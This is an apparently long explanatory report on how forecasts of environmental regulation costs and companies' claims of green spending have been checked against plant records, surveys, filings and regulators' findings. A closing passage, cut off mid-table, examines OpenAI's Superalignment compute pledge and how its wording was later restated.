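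The auctions may have distorted the price too. GAO reported that EPA's auction design produced several winning prices at once, and that they were lower than many analysts expected. EPA's *1996 SO2 Allowance Auction* lists a highest bid of $300 and a lowest winning bid of $66.05.

Later permit prices depended mostly on what firms expected the government to do. The price passed $1,200 in 2005 after EPA announced a much tighter cap, and hurricanes and damaged railway tracks pushed it up further. A court struck down the new rule in 2008, and its replacement left states little room to trade with one another. The permit price fell to 56 cents, far less than it cost to cut a ton of sulphur dioxide.

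Pew Charitable Trusts, another advocacy organisation, cites a 2003 estimate by the Office of Management and Budget that put the total cost at $1.1 billion to $1.8 billion a year. The utilities' forecast of $7.1 billion was therefore four to six times too high, although Addison was describing a bill that Congress later amended. EPA's own consultants had forecast $1.9 billion to $5.5 billion, and the bottom of that range was close to the 2003 estimate.

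### Rebuilding the cost from plant records

Most rules don't create a market, so researchers have to work out what firms bought and what they would have bought anyway. EPA's 1998 Cluster Rule limited the toxic chemicals that paper mills released into air and water, including dioxins from bleaching with chlorine. EPA forecast that the rule would require $1.54 billion in capital spending, in 1995 dollars.

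Three EPA economists, Morgan, Pasurka and Shadbegian, later checked this forecast in *Ex ante and ex post cost estimates of the Cluster Rule* (2014). They couldn't get each mill's costs, so they used a yearly survey by the paper industry's research council, which recorded spending on pollution equipment but not which rule the spending was for. They assumed that without the rule, spending would have stayed at its average for 1995 to 1997, and they counted anything above that as the cost of the rule. The table shows the calculation in millions of 1995 dollars.

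| | Baseline | 1998 | 1999 | 2000 | 2001 | Total above baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water | 319 | 288 | 340 | 364 | 170 | 66 |
| Air | 202 | 119 | 294 | 633 | 287 | 609 |

This gives a cost of $675 million, less than half the forecast. The estimate depends heavily on the baseline, and would be $503 million using 1996 alone or $882 million using 1997 alone. The economists also counted any year below the baseline as zero. Subtracting those shortfalls would have given about $410 million.

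According to the article's abstract, EPA overestimated the capital cost by 30% to 100%, but the article's detailed figures imply a larger error. EPA's forecast of $1.54 billion is 75% above the highest of the three estimates and about three times the lowest. The true error was probably smaller than those figures suggest, because the survey ended in 2002 and some mills had until 2004 or 2006 to meet parts of the rule.

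The economists also lacked data on the cost of running the equipment and on what the mills that closed would have spent had they stayed open. About 18 of the 155 mills covered by the rule closed between 1997 and 2004, though EPA had expected nine to close even without the rule. Even with 10% added to allow for closures, the measured cost was still well below EPA's forecast.

A harder problem is that some mills may have acted before the rule existed. EPA proposed it in 1993, and yearly dioxin releases fell from 70 grams in 1992 to 16 grams in mid-1995. EPA's forecast excluded anything mills had done by mid-1995, so Morgan and colleagues excluded it too. That is the right way to test the forecast, but it omits any money mills had already spent because they expected the rule.

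The paper industry's trade association expected the Cluster Rule and a companion rule to cost $2.6 billion, while EPA expected $1.8 billion. The trade press also reported a figure of $11.5 billion in 1995, but that was for the 1993 proposal, which would have required expensive equipment that the final rule did not. Comparing that figure with later spending would therefore greatly exaggerate the forecasting error.

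Data for individual plants allow a better test. *Ex Ante Costs Versus Ex Post Costs* (Morgan and Pasurka, 2023) studies EPA's 1995 rule for large incinerators that generate energy from household waste. EPA had picked the rule at random from 42 major ones, so this case avoids the usual bias towards famous mistakes.

EPA had forecast costs for a set of model plants, each representing incinerators of a certain size and type. Morgan and Pasurka matched every real incinerator to its model and compared the forecast with the equipment costs that owners had reported to the Energy Department. They counted only pollution controls added after December 1989, when EPA first proposed the rule. Nineteen plants had not changed their controls for particles and sulphur dioxide, so the rule had cost them nothing for those pollutants. A ratio of 1 in the table means that the forecast was exactly right.

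| Pollutant | Plants with data | Median ratio of actual to forecast cost | Mean ratio | Plants that cost more than forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particles and sulphur dioxide | 37 | 0.90 | 1.16 | 17 |
| Nitrogen oxides | 34 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 5 |
| Mercury | 33 | 4.68 | 7.60 | 33 |

EPA forecast costs accurately for established equipment but poorly for the two technologies new to American incinerators, which controlled mercury and nitrogen oxides. It expected mercury control to be cheap because plants would inject carbon powder into equipment they already had. Its forecast for most plants was $310,000, and the evidence available at the time included a preliminary estimate from a single plant in British Columbia. The nitrogen oxides forecast relied on three California plants from the late 1980s, and the technology improved afterwards.

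Even plant records contain mistakes. Two of the plants with the highest mercury ratios reported identical costs for mercury and nitrogen oxide equipment, which suggests they entered the same number twice. A private survey of the same industry gave a lower mean ratio for mercury, 4.74, but it also indicated that EPA's forecast was far too low. Neither source provided useful data on running costs.

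Morgan and Pasurka didn't try to test EPA's forecast of total spending, because spending far below it would have shown only that the rule covered fewer incinerators. The agency had expected the rule to cover 251 plants, but only 66 large ones were operating under it in 2000. A court had made EPA write separate rules for small incinerators, and owners had cancelled or closed other plants.

### Asking firms in confidence

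The US Census Bureau's Pollution Abatement Costs and Expenditures survey asked factories how much they spent each year to buy and run pollution equipment. The law bars the bureau from publishing a firm's answers or sharing them with a regulator, so a factory had little to gain by exaggerating.

The Census Bureau ran the survey every year from 1973 to 1994 except 1987, and since then only for 1999 and 2005. Most paper mills met the Cluster Rule between 1998 and 2001, and the survey covered only one of those years, so Morgan and colleagues relied on the industry's own figures. They also compared the running costs that mills reported to the Census for 1994 and 2005. These had fallen by 20% to 30%, and they concluded that the rule had added little to them. But two readings eleven years apart, in a shrinking industry, are weak evidence.

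Where the two surveys overlap, the figures that companies gave their own research council were not wildly inflated compared with the Census totals. The industry's totals for capital expenditure were about 4% higher from 1973 to 1986 and about 15% higher from 1988 to 1994. Some of the difference may come from methods, since the Census estimated missing answers and the industry counted them as zero.

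Honest survey answers can still miss part of the cost. A manager who buys a cleaner boiler has to guess how much of its price is for pollution control, and the costs of lost production or extra supervision end up in other accounts. Economists have tested for this by estimating how much a factory's total costs rise when its reported pollution spending rises by a dollar. If the survey captures everything, total costs should rise by about one dollar.

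Satish Joshi, Ranjani Krishnan and Lester Lave studied 55 steel mills and found that total costs rose by $10 to $11 for each extra dollar of reported environmental cost, which would mean that most of the cost was hidden. Richard Morgenstern, William Pizer and Jhih-Shyang Shih used Census data from several industries and found an increase of less than a dollar, though their margin of error included a full dollar. The increase can be less than a dollar because a plant that replaces old machinery may report part of the price as pollution control and also save money elsewhere.

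Comparisons between factories can also mislead, because a mill's age and inefficiency may raise both its production costs and its pollution-control costs. Morgenstern's team tried to avoid this by comparing each plant with itself over time. The two results differ too much to support a standard correction to the costs firms report.

Some costs fall outside the regulated firms, so surveys of those firms cannot find them. Burtraw describes an estimate that the acid rain programme would raise electricity prices, which would reduce what wages can buy and so discourage people from working, on top of the discouragement from income tax. The estimated loss was $1.06 billion a year, which would add about 70% to the programme's compliance cost.

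### Why forecasts miss

Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton (2021), in *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses*, used 28 studies of 13 major EPA rules to look for causes of error in the agency's cost estimates. Two of the three economists worked at EPA. Firms complied with ten of the rules in ways EPA had not expected. EPA had got the baseline wrong for eight rules and given too little weight to new technology for six. Few of the studies could estimate a rule's total cost. Half of them were about power plants, because power plants publish the most data.

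A cost forecast that misses a new technology usually isn't a sign of dishonesty. Laws often require EPA to base a standard on equipment that some firms already use, and EPA then assumes in its cost forecast that everyone will buy that equipment. When EPA limited arsenic in drinking water in 2001, its forecast left out an iron-based filter material that was still in pilot trials, but many water systems later chose it. A new technology can also cost much more than expected, as the incinerators did.

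Wrong baselines are usually honest mistakes too, since nobody can reliably predict fuel prices. When EPA forecast the cost of the renewable fuel rule, it assumed that by 2022 a gallon of petrol would cost almost twice as much as a gallon of ethanol, so the rule appeared to save money. In fact, the two prices stayed close. EPA's avoidable mistake was using one price forecast instead of testing several.

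A rule can also cost less than forecast because firms do less than expected. EPA expected railways to rebuild most of their long-distance locomotives to meet its 1998 standards, but they rebuilt only 6%, perhaps because it was cheaper to put up with higher running costs. This kind of error doesn't make the forecaster dishonest, but it means the low total cost isn't evidence that clean engines were cheaper than expected.

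Forecasters sometimes overestimate costs on purpose and say so. EPA described its forecast for the incinerators as a worst case because it hadn't allowed for plants that would close or never open. Fraas and colleagues explain why agencies might do this. A cautious estimate is harder to attack in court. Firms will protest a forecast that is too low, while nobody has as strong a reason to protest one that is too high. When a rule's benefits are many times its costs, a more precise cost estimate wouldn't change the decision. A worst-case forecast misleads only when people later quote it as the expected cost.

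Relying on industry data doesn't imply that the agency was dishonest either, even when a company's inflated figure ends up in the official forecast. Strategic exaggeration is the only one of these causes that does imply dishonesty, and the hardest to prove, because an inflated number looks the same whatever caused it. Fraas and colleagues didn't try to test the motives of EPA's analysts, because the studies had no data on them. The acid rain forecasts hint at exaggeration, since the utilities' consultants predicted higher costs than the government each time. But a forecaster could honestly have believed that low-sulphur coal would become more expensive.

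Companies have little reason to alarm their shareholders, so the cost forecasts they give investors are a useful comparison. Morgan and colleagues found seven paper companies whose filings gave both forecast and actual costs for the Cluster Rule. Three forecasts were close, and four were well above what the companies spent. Potlatch expected to spend $20 million to $30 million and spent $12 million. Smurfit-Stone expected to spend $310 million and had spent $232 million by the end of 2001. Companies evidently overestimate costs even when they gain nothing from it, so an overestimate by itself is poor evidence of lying.

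### The mercury rule and looking back today

The clearest recent case is EPA's 2011 rule on mercury and other toxic pollutants from power plants. EPA forecast that the rule would cost $9.6 billion a year by 2015. In June 2015 the Supreme Court ruled that EPA should have considered cost before deciding to regulate, but by then most plants had already complied or were about to.

The later estimates were much lower. Andover Technology Partners, a consulting firm, put the cost at about $2 billion a year. The utilities' trade association said companies had spent more than $18 billion in total. The two figures may be consistent. If most of the $18 billion went to equipment that lasts 20 years and investors expect a 9% annual return, it comes to about $2 billion a year before running costs.

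EPA didn't use this evidence consistently. When it withdrew the legal finding behind the rule in 2020, it still relied on the 2011 forecast, even though plants had bought the equipment years earlier. In 2023 it restored the finding and concluded that the forecast had been too high by billions of dollars a year, because natural gas had become cheaper, pollution controls had cost less than expected, and plants had needed fewer of them.

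Every president since Carter has told agencies to re-examine old rules, but Fraas and colleagues found that the reviews rarely measure what a rule actually cost and achieved. In his first term, Donald Trump ordered agencies to cut two rules for every new one, and agencies counted the savings they expected from repeal. In January 2025 he raised the number to ten. A second order the next month gave agencies 60 days to list rules whose costs to private parties outweigh their public benefits. Neither 2025 order requires agencies to measure what a rule has cost so far, and 60 days is too short for a study like those of the Cluster Rule or the incinerators.

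EPA's economists have published several such studies since 2014, but no law requires the agency to do one for each major rule. A 2019 bill from two senators would have required agencies to plan a follow-up study when they issue a rule, and then to carry it out. Fraas and colleagues recommend the same approach, because researchers who start years later have to use whatever data exist. Under such a plan, EPA could have asked each mill covered by the Cluster Rule to record its spending before and after the deadline, and Morgan and colleagues would not have had to choose among three baselines.

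## How were inflated reports of green spending found out?

Researchers checked the cost of environmental rules against permit prices, plant records and confidential surveys, but few such sources exist for companies' voluntary green spending. Campaigners, academics and journalists have instead compared a company's claims with other figures the same company publishes. In the cases that ended in large fines, a whistleblower or regulator had seen internal records.

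### Comparing words with money

Li, Trencher and Asuka (2022), in *The clean energy claims of BP, Chevron, ExxonMobil and Shell*, compared what the four oil companies wrote with what they did from 2009 to 2020. They counted 39 climate and clean-energy terms in the companies' annual reports and adjusted for the length of each report. Shell's use of "renewable" rose from 3 mentions a year to 91, and BP's use of climate terms rose from 22 to 326. They also scored each company on 25 indicators, 14 for pledges and disclosures and 11 for actions such as cutting oil production. In most years, the companies scored much better on pledges than on actions.

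From 2010 to September 2018, BP put only 2.3% of its capital expenditure into low-carbon energy, Shell 1.3%, and ExxonMobil and Chevron about 0.2% each, according to *Oil majors ‘not walking the talk’ on climate action, study confirms* (Gabbatiss, 2022). Li and colleagues had to take these figures from CDP, an organisation that collects environmental data from companies, because none of the four published a consistent yearly amount. BP had disclosed its spending for seven of the twelve years, Shell for three, and ExxonMobil and Chevron for none.

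The spending data support the conclusion that these companies were still oil companies, but they are weaker evidence of exaggeration. Companies have to describe climate risks to investors in their annual reports, and the list of terms included "methane" and "flaring", so some of the increase in green vocabulary probably came from more thorough disclosure. Li and colleagues also couldn't tell how much of the spending went to research and how much to working power plants. Carbon capture, which many environmental groups don't accept as clean energy, made up a large part of the total for Shell and Chevron.

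The companies mostly replied that the study was out of date. BP told Gabbatiss that low-carbon spending had reached 12% of its capital expenditure in 2021, and that it aimed to put 40% into "transition growth businesses" by 2025. The researchers accepted that spending had risen. They estimated that BP's and Shell's announced investments came to about 5% of capital expenditure in 2020, but Trencher warned that the companies hadn't made clear what these figures covered.

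Morningstar's *Shell and BP among firms accused of greenwashing over renewable energy* reported that BP rejected a Greenpeace estimate that 97% of its investment went to fossil fuels. BP said that 30% of its 2022 capital expenditure had gone to other businesses, which included biofuels, hydrogen, renewable power, car charging and "convenience", meaning the shops at its petrol stations. The 30% also included the purchase of Archaea, a large American biogas company. Because it included spending on shops, the 30% wasn't all clean energy investment.

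BP didn't keep to the 40% plan. In February 2025 it cut planned spending on its transition businesses to between $1.5 billion and $2 billion a year, or 10% to 13% of a total budget of about $15 billion. That is roughly the share it had reported for low-carbon energy in 2021.

*Big Oil’s ‘Low Carbon’ Investments and Lobbying Do Not Match its ‘Green’* (2022), by the think tank InfluenceMap, makes a similar comparison for a single year and adds the French company TotalEnergies. It covers 3,421 public messages from 2021, including press releases, speeches and social media posts. Sixty percent of the messages contained at least one green claim, while the companies planned to put only 12% of their 2022 capital expenditure into low-carbon activities. Shell had the widest gap, with green claims in 70% of its messages and 10% of its planned spending in low-carbon activities.

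The 60% and the 12% measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't show how much the companies exaggerated. A carmaker that spends 12% of its budget on a new model may well mention it in most of its advertising without giving a false number. Shell's spokesperson argued similarly in AFP's *Energy majors exaggerating green performance* (2022) that the company had to advertise its new low-carbon products to sell them. The comparison is better evidence of the impression the messages create. Faye Holder of InfluenceMap argued that anyone who relied on the messages would think the companies were acting to solve climate change.

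InfluenceMap's 12% is probably also too high, since it came from the companies' own disclosures, and both Shell and TotalEnergies included some natural gas in their low-carbon figures. TotalEnergies objected that the correct share for its own spending was 30%, not the 25% InfluenceMap had used. In a CNN report carried by KTVZ, ExxonMobil pointed to more than $15 billion of planned spending on "lower-emission initiatives" by 2027. The company linked this sum partly to reducing its own emissions, so some of it may pay for cleaner oil production. Both companies relied on their own definitions of green in these replies.

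Journalists who asked for the underlying figures usually didn't get them. Greenberg (2021), writing for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, asked the four oil companies in the Li study how much they spent on low-carbon projects. Only BP published clear amounts. At least 16% of its capital spending in 2021 went to low-carbon projects, which was equal to about 20% of its oil and gas spending. Shell's press office answered, "Those are not breakdowns we provide."

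### What Shell counted as renewable

In 2021 Shell announced a new segment for its financial reports, "Renewables and Energy Solutions". It covers wind and solar power, but also hydrogen, carbon capture, carbon credits, and trading in electricity and pipeline gas. Shell executives told investors that the change would make the company more transparent.

In 2023 Global Witness, a campaign group that owns Shell shares, sent its *Complaint requesting an investigation into apparent greenwashing by Shell plc* to the SEC, the US securities regulator. The group calculated that Shell's Renewables and Energy Solutions segment received $2.4 billion, or 12%, of the company's $19.7 billion capital expenditure in 2021, and that wind, solar and related equipment received $288 million, or 1.5%.

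Global Witness found the smaller figure in the same Shell annual report as the larger one, more than 250 pages later. Shell had published it because EU rules had begun to require companies to report their spending on a common list of green activities. Global Witness searched Shell's filings and found no other figure for renewable energy alone.

People had been misreading the segment's name. Global Witness cited a New York Times article that described Shell's planned spending on the segment, $2 billion to $3 billion a year, as money for wind, solar and other clean power. Representative Katie Porter, a harsh critic of Shell, used the same amount at a hearing in October 2021, when she poured out a jar of M&Ms, each representing $50 million, to show how little of Shell's budget went to renewable energy and other carbon reduction plans. On that scale, the segment's planned spending was 40 to 60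 M&Ms, and Shell's wind and solar spending that year would have been about six.

The table shows how far the answer for Shell depends on what people count.

| Source | What it counts | Share of Shell's capital expenditure |
|---|---|---|
| Shell's segment figure, 2021 | Everything in the segment, including gas trading | 12% |
| InfluenceMap, planned for 2022 | Low-carbon activities, including some gas | 10% |
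| BloombergNEF, cited by Greenberg, part of 2021 | Low-carbon activities | 9.5% |
| Global Witness, 2021 | Wind, solar and renewable equipment | 1.5% |
| Li and colleagues, 2010 to September 2018 | Low-carbon energy, including carbon capture | 1.3% |

In its defence, Shell said that its filings describe the segment as including the gas activities, according to Aberdeen Business News' *Global Witness lodges greenwashing complaint against Shell to US financial regulator*. That is true, so a careful reader could learn what the segment contained, but not how much of the money went to gas, because Shell published only a total. Global Witness argued that leaving out this breakdown made the segment's name misleading.

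It also argued that the segment might break international accounting rules, which require a company to divide its reports the way its managers divide the business. Shell had one executive in charge of renewable generation and another whose work was mostly gas and trading, and it evidently had separate figures for wind and solar. BP also had a combined "gas & low carbon energy" segment, but for 2021 it reported the spending separately, with $3.18 billion for gas and $1.56 billion for low-carbon energy. A similar split would have answered most of the complaint against Shell.

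Shell objected that the EU figure of 1.5% leaves out trading, joint ventures and early-stage businesses. Many large wind farms are joint ventures, and Global Witness conceded that it couldn't estimate what Shell spent on trading renewable electricity. The true figure therefore lies between 1.5% and 12%, but nobody outside Shell can say where.

The SEC has announced no action against Shell since the complaint. Shell said its disclosures complied with the rules, and the SEC declined to comment, according to Insurance Journal (2023), which noted that the regulator may never pursue such complaints. Global Witness had addressed the complaint to the SEC's Climate and ESG Task Force, a unit of nearly two dozen staff. (ESG stands for environmental, social and governance, the usual label for investing that considers more than profit.) The SEC closed the unit in 2024 (*ESG Enforcement*, 2024). The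 law firm Mintz wrote in *SEC Disbands ESG Task Force* that the unit had started relatively few cases, although other parts of the SEC had brought some.

Shell still uses the name, but it now spends less on the segment. In the last quarter of 2025, Shell spent $391 million of its $6,015 million capital expenditure on it, or 6.5% (Shell, 2026). In the third quarter of 2026, it spent $342 million of $7,922 million, or 4.3% (Shell, 2026). Much of the fall in share came from higher total spending, because Shell completed its purchase of a gas producer, ARC Resources, in September. The same $342 million would have been 8.1% of the previous quarter's total of $4,237 million.

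### Forecasts of green spending

Companies can also report money that they haven't spent yet. US securities rules have long required listed companies to estimate any large capital expenditure they expect to make on pollution control in the coming year. The next year's report may show what the company spent, so anyone can compare the two figures without access to its accounts.

Patten (2005), in *The accuracy of financial report projections of future environmental capital expenditures*, compared projected with actual spending and found that companies tended to spend less than they had projected. Later researchers treat this as an established pattern. *The Psychological Influences Driving Management's Disclosure of Overstated Environmental Projections*, a 2019 accounting conference paper, starts from the finding that managers often significantly overstate these projections.

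Innocent errors may explain some overestimates of environmental spending, but probably not all of them. The paper companies that overestimated what the Cluster Rule would cost them had little to gain by it, and projects run late or turn out cheaper for all kinds of reasons. Those reasons, though, should also make companies overestimate the rest of their capital spending. *Does managerial ability affect the quality of environmental financial disclosure?* reports that managers forecast total capital expenditure fairly accurately, whether or not they rank highly for ability. More able managers made smaller errors in their environmental projections. The researchers suggest that these managers know how to choose a figure that looks impressive without straying far from what they intend to spend.

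This still doesn't prove intent, because pollution projects depend on permits and deadlines that regulators change, while a company controls most of its other spending. There is some evidence of a motive. Cho, Freedman and Patten concluded in *Corporate disclosure of environmental capital expenditures* (2012) that companies use these disclosures strategically to deal with political and regulatory pressure. A large projection helps a company under pressure immediately, and few people check for a shortfall a year later.

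Li and colleagues found that Shell pledged to invest $1 billion to $2 billion a year in renewables from 2018 to 2020 but published its actual spending only for 2020. That year it spent $0.9 billion, less than it had pledged. Outsiders can't check whether it met the pledge in 2018 or 2019.

### Fund managers who overstated the green share

Investment firms make green claims about the proportion of clients' money that they manage with environmental and social criteria in mind. A high proportion attracts clients who care about those criteria. The weak point in these claims is the phrase "ESG integrated", which can mean that a fund refuses to buy certain shares, or only that an analyst looked at an environmental score before buying them.

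DWS, the fund manager majority-owned by Deutsche Bank, reported in its 2020 annual report that €459 billion of its €793 billion in assets, or 58%, was ESG integrated. Desiree Fixler, its head of sustainability, had objected internally that the firm was overstating its ESG work. DWS dismissed her in March 2021, just before it published the report. That August the Wall Street Journal reported her account, along with internal documents. In one, written shortly before the annual report came out, staff assessed that only a small fraction of the firm's investment business applied ESG integration.

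DWS denied the allegations and stood by its report. When news of American and German investigations broke later that month, its shares fell by about 14% in a day, cutting its market value by more than €1 billion. In its next annual report, DWS stopped using the old category and reported €115 billion of ESG assets, a quarter of the earlier figure. The new figure counted only products that met stricter criteria, so the drop shows how much the old one depended on a loose definition, but it doesn't show that the other €344 billion was invented.

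German police searched the offices of DWS and Deutsche Bank in May 2022, and the chief executive of DWS resigned the next day. In September 2023 the firm's American subsidiary agreed to pay the SEC $19 million. The SEC had compared the firm's written ESG integration policy with what its staff did, and found that from 2018 to 2021 it hadn't properly carried out the policy it advertised. Frankfurt prosecutors fined DWS €25 million in April 2025 because its claims to be a leader in the field didn't match reality. DWS accepted the fine and conceded that its past marketing had sometimes been "exuberant".

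Invesco, a large American fund manager, told clients between 2020 and 2022 that 70% to 94% of its parent company's assets were ESG integrated. The SEC found that these percentages included a substantial amount of money in index funds. A fund that copies an ordinary stock market index can't weigh a company's environmental record, because it buys whatever shares are in the index. Invesco also had no written definition of ESG integration. It paid $17.5 million in November 2024 without admitting or denying the findings, as is usual in SEC settlements.

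The SEC used the same method in smaller cases. BNY Mellon's investment adviser paid $1.5 million in 2022 after implying that every investment in certain funds had gone through an ESG quality review. The SEC found that many had no review score. Goldman Sachs's fund business paid $4 million the same year, partly because staff had filled in ESG questionnaires about companies after choosing to invest in them, when the firm's policy required them to do so beforehand.

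Outsiders could have spotted part of Invesco's problem because its index funds are large and public. The other firms' problems were almost impossible to see from outside because their claims were about what analysts did. Regulators could test those claims only because the firms had written down their procedures and staff had left records showing whether they followed them.

The penalties were small relative to the companies' size. Invesco's $17.5 million penalty was about 0.3% of one year's revenue. DWS lost many times more in market value than it paid in fines, because of publicity that began with a dismissed employee. In a note to clients, the law firm Wachtell Lipton (2024) recalled a warning from Gurbir Grewal, then the SEC's head of enforcement, that investors' interest in ESG may have given companies more reason to exaggerate the positive and leave out the negative.

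### The EU's list of green activities

The disputes over Shell and BP were mostly about definitions, and the EU tried to settle such definitions by law. Its Taxonomy Regulation of 2020 created a common list of green activities, with a test for each. To pass, an activity must contribute substantially to one of six environmental goals, such as limiting climate change, without doing significant harm to the other five. The company must also meet minimum standards on labour and human rights.

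Large companies have to report what share of their capital expenditure is "eligible", meaning the activity is on the list, and what share is "aligned", meaning it also passes the tests. Suppose a carmaker invests €1 billion, with €300 million going to an electric car factory and €700 million to petrol models. Since making cars is on the list, all of the spending is eligible, but at most 30% of it is aligned. The rules also define the total, which is roughly everything the company added to its long-lived assets that year, so a company can no longer choose a total that makes its green share look larger.

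The Shell case is good evidence that a legal duty can make a company disclose a figure that journalists couldn't get. Shell wouldn't give Greenberg a breakdown in November 2021, but a few months later it published the $288 million figure because EU rules required it to. It added its objections, as it was free to do.

The list didn't end the argument about what is green. In 2022 the EU added some gas-fired power plants, on conditions that include emission limits and a plan to replace a dirtier plant. Several governments and many environmental groups objected, and Austria sued. Anyone who thinks gas should never count, as Global Witness does, now has to adjust the official figure just as they would adjust a company's. They can do this because companies must report their gas spending on separate forms.

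Comparing companies is still difficult because the test for significant harm requires evidence about matters such as water, waste and chemicals, sometimes from suppliers. A firm that can't collect this evidence may report a low aligned share while another firm doing the same work reports a high one. The European Commission's advisers on the list recommended simplifying the test in early 2025.

Banks had a worse problem. They had to report the green share of their assets, but loans to small companies could hardly ever count as green, because small companies don't publish the necessary data. Those loans still counted in the total, which lowered the reported share. Suppose two banks each lend €100 million, and a fifth of every kind of loan is truly green. A bank that lends only to large companies reports 20%, while one that lends half its money to small companies reports 10%, although their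 lending is equally green. Most big banks reported shares in the low single digits, which gave investors little help in telling them apart.

### Would assurance have caught these cases?

The EU also required assurance, an independent opinion on whether reported figures follow stated rules. Its Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive made the largest listed companies obtain limited assurance, the weaker kind, on their sustainability reports from the 2024 financial year. These reports include the green share of capital expenditure. The EU originally planned to later require reasonable assurance, the standard of a financial audit.

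There have been only two rounds of these reports, so there is little direct evidence on whether assurance made them more accurate. The earlier cases give some idea of what it could catch. At DWS, a verifier who checked a sample of investments for the analysis that the firm's policy required would probably have found the gaps, since the SEC found them that way. At Invesco, a verifier should have refused to give an opinion because there was no written definition to check against, and that refusal would have been a useful warning.

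Assurance would not have changed Shell's $2.4 billion figure, because the figure followed Shell's published definition. An auditor already examines how Shell divides its business into segments. A verifier could confirm that gas trading was in the right segment but would have no say over the segment's name.

The projections that Patten studied are also hard to verify. An accountant can confirm that a forecast matches the company's internal budget and uses reasonable assumptions, but not that the company will spend the money. Comparing last year's forecast with this year's spending is cheaper and more informative, if the company reports both.

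### Outside reviews of green bonds

A green bond is a loan from investors that the borrower promises to use for environmental projects. Companies and governments now issue more than $500 billion of them a year. Most borrowers follow voluntary principles, under which they describe which projects qualify, track the money and report how they spent it. The principles also recommend an outside review, which most borrowers buy before the sale.

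The usual review is an opinion on the issuer's plan, written by a reviewer the issuer chooses and pays. Traditionally, no regulator supervised these reviewers. In 2017 the Spanish oil company Repsol sold €500 million of green bonds to make its refineries more energy-efficient, with a favourable opinion from the reviewer Vigeo Eiris. The Climate Bonds Initiative, a non-profit that keeps a widely used database of green bonds, left the bond out because the money would extend the life of oil refineries. The two organisations disagreed about what counts as green, as Shell and Global Witness did.

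Research is mixed on whether the reviews mean anything. In a 2021 study of corporate green bonds, the economist Caroline Flammer found that issuers' emissions fell and their environmental ratings rose after the sale. Share prices also reacted more favourably when a third party had certified the bond. This fits the theory that a costly, checkable act is a credible signal. But firms that are about to become cleaner may be more likely to issue green bonds, and her comparison with similar firms only partly corrects for this. A 2020 study by economists at the Bank for International Settlements found that green bond issuers didn't necessarily have low or falling company-wide emissions.

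Those results can both be true because a green bond labels only some of a company's money. Suppose a power company was going to build a €200 million wind farm anyway, and had €200 million in cash for it. It sells a green bond, builds the wind farm with the proceeds, and uses the cash for a gas plant. A reviewer can accurately report that every euro of the bond went to the wind farm, even though the bond added nothing to the company's green spending. Reviewers check where the money went, but not the baseline, which is what the company would have built without the bond.

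The EU has tightened the reviews with its own green bond label, available since December 2024. To use the label, an issuer must put at least 85% of the money into activities that meet the tests on the EU's list. An outside reviewer must check both the plan before the sale and the report on how the issuer spent the money, and the EU's securities regulator supervises the reviewers. This deals with loose definitions and unsupervised reviewers, but the baseline problem remains. The label is also voluntary, so a company with a weak project can still sell an ordinary green bond.

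### What the EU had cut by late 2026

In February 2025, before companies had got used to these duties, the European Commission proposed reducing them, arguing that reporting cost companies too much and hurt their competitiveness. That April the EU postponed reporting by two years for companies that hadn't started yet.

The final version, adopted in February 2026, limits the reporting duty to companies with more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million in yearly sales. The original law would have covered about 50,000 companies. The Commission estimated that its own proposal would exempt about 80% of them, and the final version exempts more. It also drops the planned move to reasonable assurance, which leaves limited assurance as the permanent standard. In December 2025, the body that drafts the detailed reporting rules proposed removing about 61% of the mandatory data points.

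A proposed EU law that would have required companies to get independent verification before advertising a product as green stalled in June 2025, when the European Commission said it intended to withdraw the proposal. Since September 2026, however, another EU law has banned vague claims such as "eco-friendly" on consumer products unless the seller can show recognised environmental performance. That law doesn't cover what companies tell investors about their capital expenditure.

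The Commission separately simplified reporting on the list of green activities, starting with reports covering 2025. It cut the number of data points for non-financial companies by about 64% and allowed companies to skip assessing activities that together make up less than 10% of their capital expenditure. It also corrected part of the banks' problem by removing loans to companies outside the reporting rules from the denominator.

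That last change spares companies from assessing activities that hardly matter to their finances. But an oil company's green activities may be the ones below the threshold. Wind, solar and related equipment were 1.5% of Shell's capital expenditure in 2021. A company with the same figures today could leave them unassessed, and a group like Global Witness would then have no official number to compare with the 12%.

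## What have AI developers said about the cost of safety, and what is known?

Global Witness could use the EU's list of green activities to compare Shell's number with an official one. Critics of AI developers have nothing similar, because no government requires a developer to publish what it spends on safety. They have one famous pledge, one recent figure for the cost of monitoring, a few estimates by outsiders and some forecasts of what regulation will cost.

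### What OpenAI promised

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a research team called Superalignment, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the researcher Jan Leike. The team had four years to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. OpenAI's announcement, *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), described its pledge of computing power in two ways. In the opening paragraph, the company promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Further down, it said it would use the same 20% "over the next four years" on the general problem of aligning superintelligence, and that it expected "many teams to contribute".

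"This effort" sounds like the new team. Under the longer version, OpenAI could count work on the problem by anyone in the company. The announcement was clearer about the baseline, saying that the team's work added to existing work to make current models such as ChatGPT safer. By that wording, money spent on filtering ChatGPT's answers wouldn't count.

OpenAI's pledge was for 20% of the compute it had secured by July 2023, a fixed amount that would become a smaller share of the company's total as it bought more chips. Later that month, Shapira's *OpenAI Wants to Harness AI. It Should Pause Instead* left out the date limit and described the pledge as 20% of the company's "compute resources". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also left it out in August 2024, after US senators had asked about the pledge, when he restated it on X as at least 20% of computing resources for safety efforts across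 the whole company.

Altman's version takes the share from a larger total but defines what counts much more loosely. It includes work on current models, which the announcement had treated as separate, so a company that already used a fifth of its compute on filters, testing and security could keep the promise without any new spending.

### What the team received

By then the team no longer existed. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI reassigned the remaining staff of about 25. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cited six people familiar with the team who said it had never received anything close to 20%. OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for extra "flex" capacity between budgets, but managers routinely refused the team's requests.

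One of these people told Kahn that nobody had ever explained how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% each year for four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and most of it in the fourth. Suppose OpenAI had 10,000 chips in July 2023 and doubled its stock every year, reaching 80,000 in the fourth year. The table shows how many chips the team would get under each of these readings and under Altman's later one.

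| Reading of the pledge | Chips in year 1 | Chips in year 4 | Total, in chip-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of everything OpenAI has, as it grows | 2,000 | 16,000 | 30,000 |
| 20% of the July 2023 chips, every year | 2,000 | 2,000 | 8,000 |
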